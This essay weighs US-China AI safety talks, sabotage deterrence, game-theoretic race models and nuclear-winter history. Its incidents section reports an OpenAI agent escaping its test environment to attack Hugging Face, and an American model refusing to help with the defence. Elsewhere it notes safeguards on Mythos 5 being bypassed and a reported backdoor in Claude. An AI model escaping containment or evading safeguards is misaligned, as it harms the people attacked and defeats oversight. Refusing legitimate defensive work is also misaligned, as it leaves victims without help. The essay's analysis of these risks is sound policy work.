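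One proposed precedent is the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The Chinese government first praised the work, then punished him after a worldwide outcry and brought its rules closer to foreign ones. The comparison is limited because edited babies offered China no military or economic advantage, and Beijing acted only after a scandal.

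Others want the talks to go further. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a research institute in Washington, urged both governments to share their concerns about loss of control and begin discussing how to slow AI development. Pressure within China may also be growing. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* on 1 December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

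Mallaby himself reports two objections from people he respects. Jack Goldsmith, a professor at Harvard Law School, told him that it would be hard to define what an AI treaty forbids, because the same model can serve a hospital or a hacker, whereas inspectors can recognise a nuclear weapon. Former officials told him that they had tried talking to Beijing and that it could not be trusted. The official talks in Geneva in 2024 partly support the former officials. Singer agrees that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the chip controls lifted.

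Chinese officials still raise AI safety and access to AI together. In an interview reported in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, called for joint "guardrails and brakes" and asked the United States not to shut China out of the technology. He may want both, but an outsider cannot tell which he would give up to get the other.

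### The lead first

Chris McGuire, Mallaby's colleague and opponent in the podcast, ran American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He favours talks on safety but does not expect them to change what Beijing wants. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he argues that Chinese leaders fear falling further behind the United States more than they fear a terrorist with a dangerous model. He therefore expects them to use safety talks to seek chips and to refuse any limit that would stop them catching up.

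His remedy depends on computing power. He estimates that in 2026 China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms. Each new generation of models needs far more than the last, so a shortage that Chinese companies can work around today should hurt them more every year. He puts the American lead at about eight months. He thinks it could grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington stopped chip smuggling and closed legal gaps, such as the one that lets Chinese firms rent American chips over the internet.

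Beijing would then want to negotiate limits on the American systems that frightened it. McGuire thinks China would also be more likely to keep its word, since better American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating. He considers both alternatives reckless: letting China catch up and hoping for good faith, or waiting for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis.

In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September, McGuire argues that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either when the two sides were equal or after one had decided that it could not win. His example of the latter is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By then, he writes, Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford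 the race.

The history does not fully fit that argument. The Soviet Union was far behind when it signed the test ban in 1963, although McGuire can fairly reply that both sides had already collected the test data they needed. Gorbachev also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so losing the race was not his only reason to sign in 1987. All these cases involve the same two rivals, and neither depended on the other for the main ingredient of its weapons, whereas Chinese AI companies still partly depend on American chips.

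In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company competes with Chinese laboratories, so it also has a commercial interest in this position. The position is compatible with Dario Amodei's call for cooperation with China if the lead is used to get a better agreement.

*Before parity*, an unsigned essay published by China Books Review in April 2026, also argues that serious negotiation will have to wait, but it expects a credible conversation about control only once China's capabilities are comparable to those of the United States, if nuclear history is a guide. It recommends that Washington meanwhile use its temporary lead to establish rules that it would want China to follow later. For example, the developer of a model that crossed a defined threshold would hold it back while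 others repaired their software, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models moved ahead. The essay also suggests letting selected Chinese firms have their software tested with Mythos, provided that Anthropic's engineers ran the tests.

*Before parity* warns that the further behind China believes itself to be, the more it gains from sabotage. This matters for McGuire's plan because a two-year lead might provoke attacks on American laboratories before it persuaded Beijing to negotiate.

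Chinese suspicion of American safety warnings extends to safety talks. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline.

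The Chinese suspicion has some basis, given how American officials used talk of stability in the START negotiations. McGuire openly recommends pairing talks with "maximum pressure", which Chinese officials could quote as proof. But a safety measure can serve American interests and still protect Chinese citizens, which weakens the Chinese argument.

American sceptics disagree about whether Beijing wants an agreement. McGuire says China has long refused substantive arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) says China strongly favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. Both can be right only if Beijing wants an agreement that would bind the United States but not China.

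Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, rejects the idea that China would settle for permanent second place. He still wants Washington to threaten to hold China back, but as a way to get a binding deal on the pace of development in both countries. McGuire's plan also postpones agreement until Beijing gives up the race. McGuire grants that neither government wants a terrorist group to build a biological weapon with AI, but his plan leaves that danger in place for as long as Beijing keeps competing.

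### Each for its own reasons

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks a binding agreement is probably out of reach for now, but that both countries can make progress without one. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each government keeps developing AI while reducing its dangers, because it believes its own security requires this whatever the other does. The most important decisions are therefore domestic. Each government would have to admit privately that it was vulnerable and act on that, but it would not have to tell its rival.

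Talks would support this plan in two ways. Specialists could exchange methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control. Some of that knowledge would also help the other side build better systems, so Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. Officials would also learn how well their counterparts understood a risk, since it is hard to bluff through a long technical discussion. That understanding would not prove that the other side was acting on the risk, but seeing it might keep each side from assuming that the other had abandoned all caution.

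Sheehan opposes trading Chinese safety measures for American chips. He argues that the work of keeping advanced AI safe changes as the systems change, and that people who do it only as a concession to a foreign government will not do it well. He would walk away from talks if Chinese officials wanted only chips. Singer also rejects the trade, so Mallaby is unusual among supporters of talks in being willing to consider it.

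This reasoning applies better to research than to simple rules. A laboratory ordered to look for signs of deception can do the work badly and report that it found none, but anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights. Mallaby's central demand is therefore one of the few that Washington could secure through a bargain without having to care about Chinese motives.

Events in September partly supported Sheehan's view. American officials kept chip controls out of the New York talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Two days earlier, Gewirtz and Sheehan's *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) had argued that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) takes much the same position, arguing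 that Washington can make the race safer without trusting Beijing or sharing its best models with it.

The permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon, is a good precedent from the Cold War. The United States shared information about such technology with the Soviet Union because each country was safer if the other's weapons could not go off without orders. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that earlier contacts helped make that cooperation work, while a lack of them hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan. RAND also cautions that many technologies for making AI safer have other uses, while permissive action links have few.

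Whether self-interest is enough depends on what a government would have to give up. Testing whether a model can help with pathogens takes a few weeks and protects a government's own people, even if its rival tests nothing. Delaying a model that might decide the race is much harder to justify if the rival doesn't delay too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, in which case both countries would need to adapt quickly.

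### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed a counterpart to mutual assured destruction, which they named mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, a column by the economist Sebastien Laye, explains the idea, which works as follows:

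1. A state starts a large project to gain a decisive lead in AI.
2. Its rivals see danger in either outcome, because success would put them at its mercy and an accident could release a system that nobody controls.
3. They threaten to sabotage the project, by secretly corrupting the training of its models or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres.
4. The state expects this and does not make the attempt.

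The scheme is appealing because it requires so little goodwill. A government that thinks its rival is lying about safety can still believe that the rival will protect itself. States have also done something like this before. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium enrichment machines around 2010. Iran replaced them and continued its programme, so the case is better evidence that sabotage is possible than that it stops a determined state.

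Detection is a serious difficulty. Satellites can find a data centre from its size and power supply, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An improved algorithm may leave no visible trace. Spies might supply some of the missing information, but a state that relied on them could miss an important project or attack an unimportant one.

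Unlike a nuclear launch, a bid for AI dominance has no clear, agreed beginning. Suppose the share of a company's research done by its AI models rises from a third to half, then to four-fifths. A rival state that strikes when the share is a third may be attacking ordinary business, but if it waits until four-fifths, it may be too late. If the rival announced a limit, the company could stop just short of it and keep working, but a secret limit could not deter anyone.

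Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. If China bombed a data centre in Virginia, an American president would face strong pressure to retaliate. Covert sabotage carries a different risk, because training runs fail for many innocent reasons and an American laboratory might blame China for a failure caused by its own faulty code.

These problems arise partly because the comparison with assured destruction is inexact. A country with a second-strike capability can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened and then retaliate. Sabotage must come before the rival succeeds, which makes it more like a first strike, with the same pressure to act quickly on poor information. The target also has a strong incentive to hide and protect its data centres, and if it protects them well enough, the threat of sabotage disappears.

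Supporters can answer that deterrence does not require certainty. A government might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rivals had a fair chance of wrecking. Laye writes that the scheme would need clearly communicated thresholds, transparency into data centres, and data centres built away from civilians. These would reduce the dangers, but the first two would require rivals to cooperate. The scheme was attractive because it seemed to need no cooperation. Laye doubts the nuclear analogy and thinks the United States can and should lead.

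### Where they part

The disagreement is partly about whether a government benefits from being careful when its rival is not. It does if the country that builds an uncontrollable system is likely to suffer first, and in that case Sheehan's approach could achieve a good deal. If advanced AI mainly gives its owner power over others, a government that is careful alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and the case for a binding agreement or a credible threat is stronger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that both dangers are real.

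They also disagree about what could convince leaders. Singer thinks that tests and technical evidence have already changed how the Chinese discuss the technology, and Mallaby thinks that experts there are ready for that discussion. McGuire expects Beijing to change its priorities only when it fears American capabilities enough, or after a disaster. In Sheehan's view, each government must be convinced of the danger to itself, but he doesn't say how that would happen if its own experts failed to persuade it.

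Finally, the four views differ on how wide the gap between the two countries needs to be. McGuire wants it wide enough that China gives up hope of closing it, while *Before parity* predicts that credible negotiation won't begin until it has nearly closed. Sheehan's plan can begin whatever the size of the gap. Mutual sabotage requires only that each state be able to reach the other's data centres, which a country can do even if its own models are some way behind.

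## Whether the danger gives both sides a reason to hold back

Nuclear danger came chiefly from retaliation. A Soviet leader who considered a nuclear attack in 1970 had to fear the American reply. Part of the danger from AI would be self-inflicted, because a Chinese or American laboratory that lost control of an advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe in its own country without any decision by the rival.

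In one respect this strengthens the case for restraint. Retaliation depended on the enemy having surviving weapons and the will to use them, so a government could hope to destroy the weapons, shoot them down or frighten the enemy into holding fire. None of that would help against a country's own AI system. The country would have to learn how to control the system or decide not to build it.

The case is weaker in two other respects. The nuclear powers had tested their warheads hundreds of times and nobody doubted that they would explode, whereas nobody can measure the chance that an advanced AI system will escape control. A nuclear power could also hold back alone. The United States could still retaliate after it stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, even as the Soviet force kept growing. But a country that stopped developing advanced AI would still be exposed to whatever its rival built, including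 its rival's mistakes.

### A game between two states

Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race towards the most advanced AI or to hold back. Winning the race is worth 100 points and losing is worth −50. If both hold back, each gets 30, because they keep the benefits of safer AI and neither dominates the other. Each state loses 1,000 points in a catastrophe, whoever caused it.

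Let s be the chance of catastrophe if one state races, and r the chance if both do. Two racers win equally often, so without a catastrophe each can expect 25, halfway between 100 and −50. The average results are:

racing alone = 100 × (1 − s) − 1,000 × s = 100 − 1,100s

holding back while the rival races = −50 × (1 − s) − 1,000 × s = −50 − 950s

racing while the rival races = 25 × (1 − r) − 1,000 × r = 25 − 1,025r

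If the rival holds back, a state gets 30 by also holding back. Holding back is therefore the better reply when 100 − 1,100s is below 30, which means s is above about 6.4 percent. The table shows one state's average result at three levels of risk.

| Risk with one racer, with two | Rival holds back, state races | Both hold back | Both race | Rival races, state holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 7% | 45 | 30 | −46.75 | −97.5 |
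| 8%, 10% | 12 | 30 | −77.5 | −126 |
| 20%, 30% | −120 | 30 | −282.5 | −240 |

At 5 and 7 percent, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and end up with −46.75, although they could have had 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both dislike.

At 8 and 10 percent, the game is a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than hold back alone. It should hold back only if it is at least 73 percent confident that its rival will too.

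At 20 and 30 percent, restraint is best whatever the rival does. This result depends on the second racer adding a good deal of danger, as well as on the risk being high. If one state is already racing at a risk of 20 percent, the other does better by joining unless that would push the risk above about 26 percent. If joining added no danger, the second state would do better to join at any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. A leader who thinks the rival will build the system anyway, and that a second project would add little danger, therefore has a reason to race even while expecting disaster.

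The 6.4 percent threshold depends on the points assigned to each outcome. A leader who thought a catastrophe was only twice as bad as winning was good would race against a restrained rival until the risk passed 23 percent, while one who thought it was 100 times as bad would stop at 0.7 percent. Safety research that cut the risks from 8 and 10 percent to 5 and 7 would improve every outcome that involves racing, but it would also give a reason to race to two states that had been holding back.

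### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Two governments are unlikely to estimate the risks identically. Suppose Washington puts the risks at 5 and 7 percent and Beijing puts them at 8 and 10. Washington races whatever Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it races too, although it would have preferred both sides to hold back and thinks the race is more dangerous than Washington does. The same happens if the estimates are swapped.

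If Beijing instead believed the risks were 20 and 30 percent, it would hold back even while Washington raced. Washington would expect an average payoff of 45 and have no reason to stop, while Beijing would expect −240. Beijing would slow its own laboratories out of alarm but remain exposed to an American accident.

The two governments could also agree about the risks without knowing it. If both privately put the risks at 8 and 10 percent, but each is sure that the other puts them at 5 and 7, both race. Admitting their fears to each other could then change the outcome even without a treaty. But a government that intends to race also gains if its rival holds back, so it has a motive to exaggerate its own fears. Each side therefore has some reason to dismiss the other's warnings as a trick, as people in both capitals did in September 2026.

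### What published models add

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually believe that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this belief also implies three dangers. Rivals would have reason to attack before the project succeeded. A system able to defeat any army would be an enormous threat if it escaped control, and escape would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires very fast progress. Whoever controlled the system could also seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

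Katzke and Futerman also argue that states could cooperate even if they could check on each other only imperfectly. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine, far below the 73 percent required in the game above. Raising the risks in that game to 15 and 18 percent would lower the requirement to 26 percent, so they are right that greater danger makes trust easier. But their low figure comes from assuming a very large gain from cooperation, which advocates of racing dispute.

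Another of their examples shows how a frightened government could still race. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it builds. In the game above, counting defeat as −1,000 instead of −50 would leave the 6.4 percent threshold unchanged, because a state whose rival holds back cannot lose the race. But at risks of 8 and 10 percent, the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back would rise from 73 to more than 96 percent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about the threshold but discusses the required confidence less.

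*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Its formulas imply that, for two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the states are twice as uncertain about what it takes to build superintelligence, these figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is less likely to bring victory.

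These thresholds are low partly because a state that pauses in the model gives up little. It can still win later and safely, even against a state that keeps racing. In another possible outcome of the model, a comfortable leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing, because the laggard's best hope is to cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about laggards. It finds that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the state is fairly weak.

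*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each state chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and examines what happens when rivals know more about each other. States tend to compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut corners to get ahead when they discover a narrow one. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

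Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples that are suggestive but not strong tests of their model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, according to their paper, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This fits their prediction that a state which wrongly believes it is losing will take risks. But the main danger of that race was war, and their model concerns accidents with a new technology.

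They also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's project can cause a disaster too. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that this possibility can make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. Both can be true, because a state that can leave the race has more reason to do so if its own project would add to the danger, while a state that stays in has less reason to take precautions if its rival may cause the disaster anyway.

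Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country which races risks being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of AI. They make this argument in prose, but the game above can show why the added risk of war matters. If the chance of losing control is 5 percent and racing adds a 2 percent chance of an equally terrible war, the total of 7 percent is above the threshold and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The likelihood of such a war is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival's project but also less likely to restrain their own.

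They also doubt that China is racing. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they fear that American talk of a race could start one. If they are right, the United States faces a rival that is holding back and needs only to judge whether the risk exceeds the threshold. But public behaviour is limited evidence of what a government plans in secret. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. This is a company's plan rather than national policy, but a government that lets its companies race is not holding back in the sense these models require.

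### What would count as winning

All these games depend on there being something to win. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In their model, countries can choose only how carefully to proceed. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once countries expect more harm from haste than advantage from being first, but the model cannot show when both countries would prefer that nobody built AGI.

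Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question how much advantage a country would gain by reaching AGI first. AI progress may be gradual, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, whereas advocates of racing often imagine a single level that would let its owner dominate everyone below it. A rival that stayed close could also steal the leading model or sabotage the project. A country that reached AGI first would still have to keep control of every later, more powerful system.

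If these objections lower the value of winning from 100 points to 50, restraint becomes the better reply to a restrained rival at a risk of just 1.9 percent. If winning is worth less than 30, restraint is the better reply even with no risk. But the objections are uncertain, because AI systems that improve their successors could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede this and reply that such rapid progress would raise the risk of losing control as well as the value of winning.

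A race without a finishing line would also be a repeated game, in which two states choose again every few months and can respond to each other's moves. Each might hold back because it expects the other to retaliate if it speeds up. That can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if each state notices the other's acceleration in time and one burst of speed cannot decide the contest.

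The models also treat each country as a single person. In practice, a company's executives might receive much of the gain from a successful system while the whole population bears the risk. Roussel and colleagues add that a president facing an election may choose differently from one who weighs the country's interests over decades. Either problem could keep a country racing at a level of risk that its government would refuse if it thought carefully.

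Expert opinion suggests that the risk could exceed the 6.4 percent threshold. According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. But the researchers were judging the future of AI as a whole, while the threshold in the game applies to the risk that one country adds by racing. Presidents and party leaders may also estimate the risk very differently from the researchers.

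### Nuclear winter

Some nuclear dangers did not depend on the enemy. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the United States went ahead with its bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Teller and others stayed worried until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had pushed the project forward, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

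The closest parallel to losing control of AI came forty years later. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks, two atmospheric chemists, calculated that fires in a nuclear war could produce enough smoke to darken much of the northern hemisphere. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published estimates of the cooling in *Science*. They estimated that inland temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C in a war with several thousand megatons of explosions, and that even 100 megatons on major cities might bring months of freezing weather.

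That winter, Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a large first strike could be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because the smoke would spread to the attacker's own farmland. Even an attacker who could destroy every enemy missile would not be safe, so the findings cast doubt on the hope behind decades of work on counterforce and missile defence.

Soviet scientists soon reported similar results. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre, used a three-dimensional climate model adapted from an American one and found that the continents would cool by tens of degrees. In November 1983 scientists in Washington and Moscow compared their findings over a satellite link. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the Soviet work relied heavily on American models and data, as an American intelligence assessment noted in December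 1984. The assessment also noted that Moscow was using the subject for propaganda.

Other scientists thought the first estimates were too severe. The *Science* study had modelled a single column of air, leaving out the winds and the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that their three-dimensional model showed much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. They thought the most apocalyptic outcomes were very unlikely, but still expected serious damage to food supplies.

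The dispute has continued. In 2007 Stenchikov, by then working in the United States, calculated with Alan Robock and Luke Oman that 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the planet by an average of seven or eight degrees, and that the effect would last for years. In 2018 a group led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than Robock and others had estimated. The main uncertainties are how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. These matter strategically because an attacker who struck only remote missile silos could hope to start fewer fires, much as a government might hope that its own AI project was careful enough.

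Reagan and Gorbachev both said that research on nuclear winter had impressed them. In February 1985 Reagan told the *New York Times* that a nuclear war might end in no victory for anyone, and compared nuclear winter to the cold summer that had followed a great volcanic eruption. In 2000 Gorbachev recalled that Russian and American scientists' work on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

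These statements are good evidence that the idea reached them, but weaker evidence that it changed their policies. Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, before most of the research appeared. In March 1985 his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, sent Congress a report that used the possibility of nuclear winter as an argument for SDI and newer weapons. Gorbachev was speaking many years later, and he had other reasons to want disarmament, including the cost of the arms race.

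By 1983 the threat of retaliation with thousands of warheads already gave each superpower a reason not to attack, so historians cannot tell how either would have behaved if nuclear winter had been the only danger. Fear of losing control of AI would have to restrain the United States and China largely without the added threat of retaliation.

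## What could convince leaders before a catastrophe

By the end of 1954, President Eisenhower had photographs of Hiroshima, fallout measurements from the Castle Bravo test and an official estimate that a war in 1957 could kill 9.6 million Americans. Neither Trump nor Xi is known to have evidence this concrete about the dangers of AI.

Leaders could come to believe in the danger because of a visible disaster, a demonstration that harms few people or none, or analysis by experts they trust. A disaster would probably be the most convincing, but restraint is meant to prevent one. Asia Society does not expect AI to have a "Trinity Moment", a counterpart to the first atomic test in July 1945 that would make leaders in both capitals take the danger seriously. Private companies build AI, sell it to the public and improve it through frequent software updates, so its dangers are likely to grow without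 one dramatic event. In April 2026, however, a single model alarmed both governments.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that month and kept it from the public because it could hack into computers. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes some of the flaws it found. One had been in OpenBSD, a respected operating system that runs firewalls, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any computer using it. Another, 16 years old, was in software that many programs use to play video. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos linked several flaws into a chain that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Small flaws that may be of little use to an intruder on their own can together make a complete attack.

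Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos, with $100 million in credits, so that they could repair their software first. Ferguson cites some outside confirmation from Mozilla's founder, who acknowledged that Mythos had hacked the Firefox browser. Anthropic estimated that open-source and foreign models would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and Ferguson thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may already have done so. Officials were therefore reacting to a real ability that one company could not expect to keep to itself for long.

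Mythos frightened leaders because of what a person could do with it. It demonstrated the risk of misuse, and gave them little reason to change their minds about loss of control.

### The lessons Washington and Beijing drew

On 24 April a US Treasury official said that Trump and Xi would discuss AI in Beijing, including how to coordinate on safety and threats from non-state groups. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a commentary by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, explains why alarm might lead Washington to cooperate with China. If the United States reviewed powerful models before release and China did not, American companies would lose time and criminals could get the same abilities from Chinese models. Dario Amodei had estimated that China was only six to twelve months behind Mythos, so this would soon become a practical problem.

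Many Americans drew the other lesson, that their country had to stay ahead. Ferguson quotes Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, telling a journalist that the "ultimate threat" was someone using AI and biological data to make something ten times worse than Covid. In the same conversation Bessent said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." On 21 May Trump postponed an order on voluntary testing because he did not want to hinder the American lead over China, and he signed a weaker version twelve days later. A month after it caused widespread alarm, Anthropic urged the government to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

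The Chinese government's reaction is harder to establish. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, cites an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who called for research on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for "national strategic assets". The passage he quotes is about new technologies in general, so it is weak evidence of what Chen thought of Mythos. Ferguson compares the months when only the United States had models like Mythos to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He fears that Xi might expect an American cyberattack and act first, perhaps by taking control of shipping around Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips are made. He is inferring Xi's thoughts from the strategic situation, but he is right that a demonstration can make a rival more dangerous as well as more careful.

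Chinese companies set out to match the American models. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese laboratories were tuning their open-weight models for cyber tasks while some American laboratories slowed their releases. One Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. It also said its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5, the successor to the April model, on an important cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). But Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored only 32.2 percent for hacking ability in a British and American study in July, against an average of 76.2 percent for the best American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

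Both governments also moved to restrict access to their countries' AI models. The American export controls of 12 June followed a report from Amazon that researchers had got round the safeguards on Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). By early July Chinese officials were also discussing restrictions, and said they might treat the theft or leak of a Chinese company's model technology as a national security offence. The governments may fear what others would do with the models, or may just want to keep an advantage.

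Mythos seems to have made officials take misuse more seriously and helped restart official talks, but it did not persuade either government to slow down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump said after the September summit that he still meant to outpace China. Shortly before, Chinese state media had called American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook". President Truman reacted similarly to the Soviet atomic test of 1949, ordering work on a more powerful bomb.

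### Incidents as warnings

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. This was closer to loss of control than anything officials feared from Mythos. An American model refused to help with the defence, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from Z.ai.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, treats the episode as a reason to cooperate. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes emergency contact points between the two governments. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi announced a channel for incidents. The escape may have helped, but officials had been discussing an emergency channel since the spring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has wondered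 what would have happened if the company had not disclosed the attack. His question applies to any incident that might change leaders' minds, because a government cannot act on a warning that a company keeps to itself.

Another discovery had the opposite effect. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao lists this among actions that deepened mistrust. A security hole can come from carelessness or espionage, and a government that already suspects its rival is likely to assume espionage.

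In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay on the language of racing, Xiao argues that people may not be able to tell an AI system's failure from a deliberate act, and that AI works so fast that they will have little time to find out. China and the United States have faced a similar problem without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington blamed an outdated map. Beijing rejected the explanation and suspended arms control talks, the kind of contact that might have reduced the suspicion.

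Geopolitechs argues that governments usually regulate a technology after a shock. One of its examples is Chernobyl, which led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents. The argument is plausible, but the examples are all shocks that led to rules, so they cannot show how often no rules follow. Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that a disaster's effect on policy depended heavily on whether organised experts and campaigners were ready to use it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over who should pay for spills. His cases are domestic, and no rival power stood to gain from American caution.

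The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline but also gave the Soviet Union a new reason to build more missiles. Judging by these cases, an AI incident is most likely to produce cooperation if its cause is clear, it harms the country whose system failed, and officials already have a remedy. An unexplained failure that harms the rival country could easily make the race worse.

### Scientists who meet

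In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on a list of things that AI systems should never do. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most honoured computer scientists. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises these red lines, which rule out developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists proposed enforcing the red lines by requiring developers to demonstrate to their own government that a system would not cross them.

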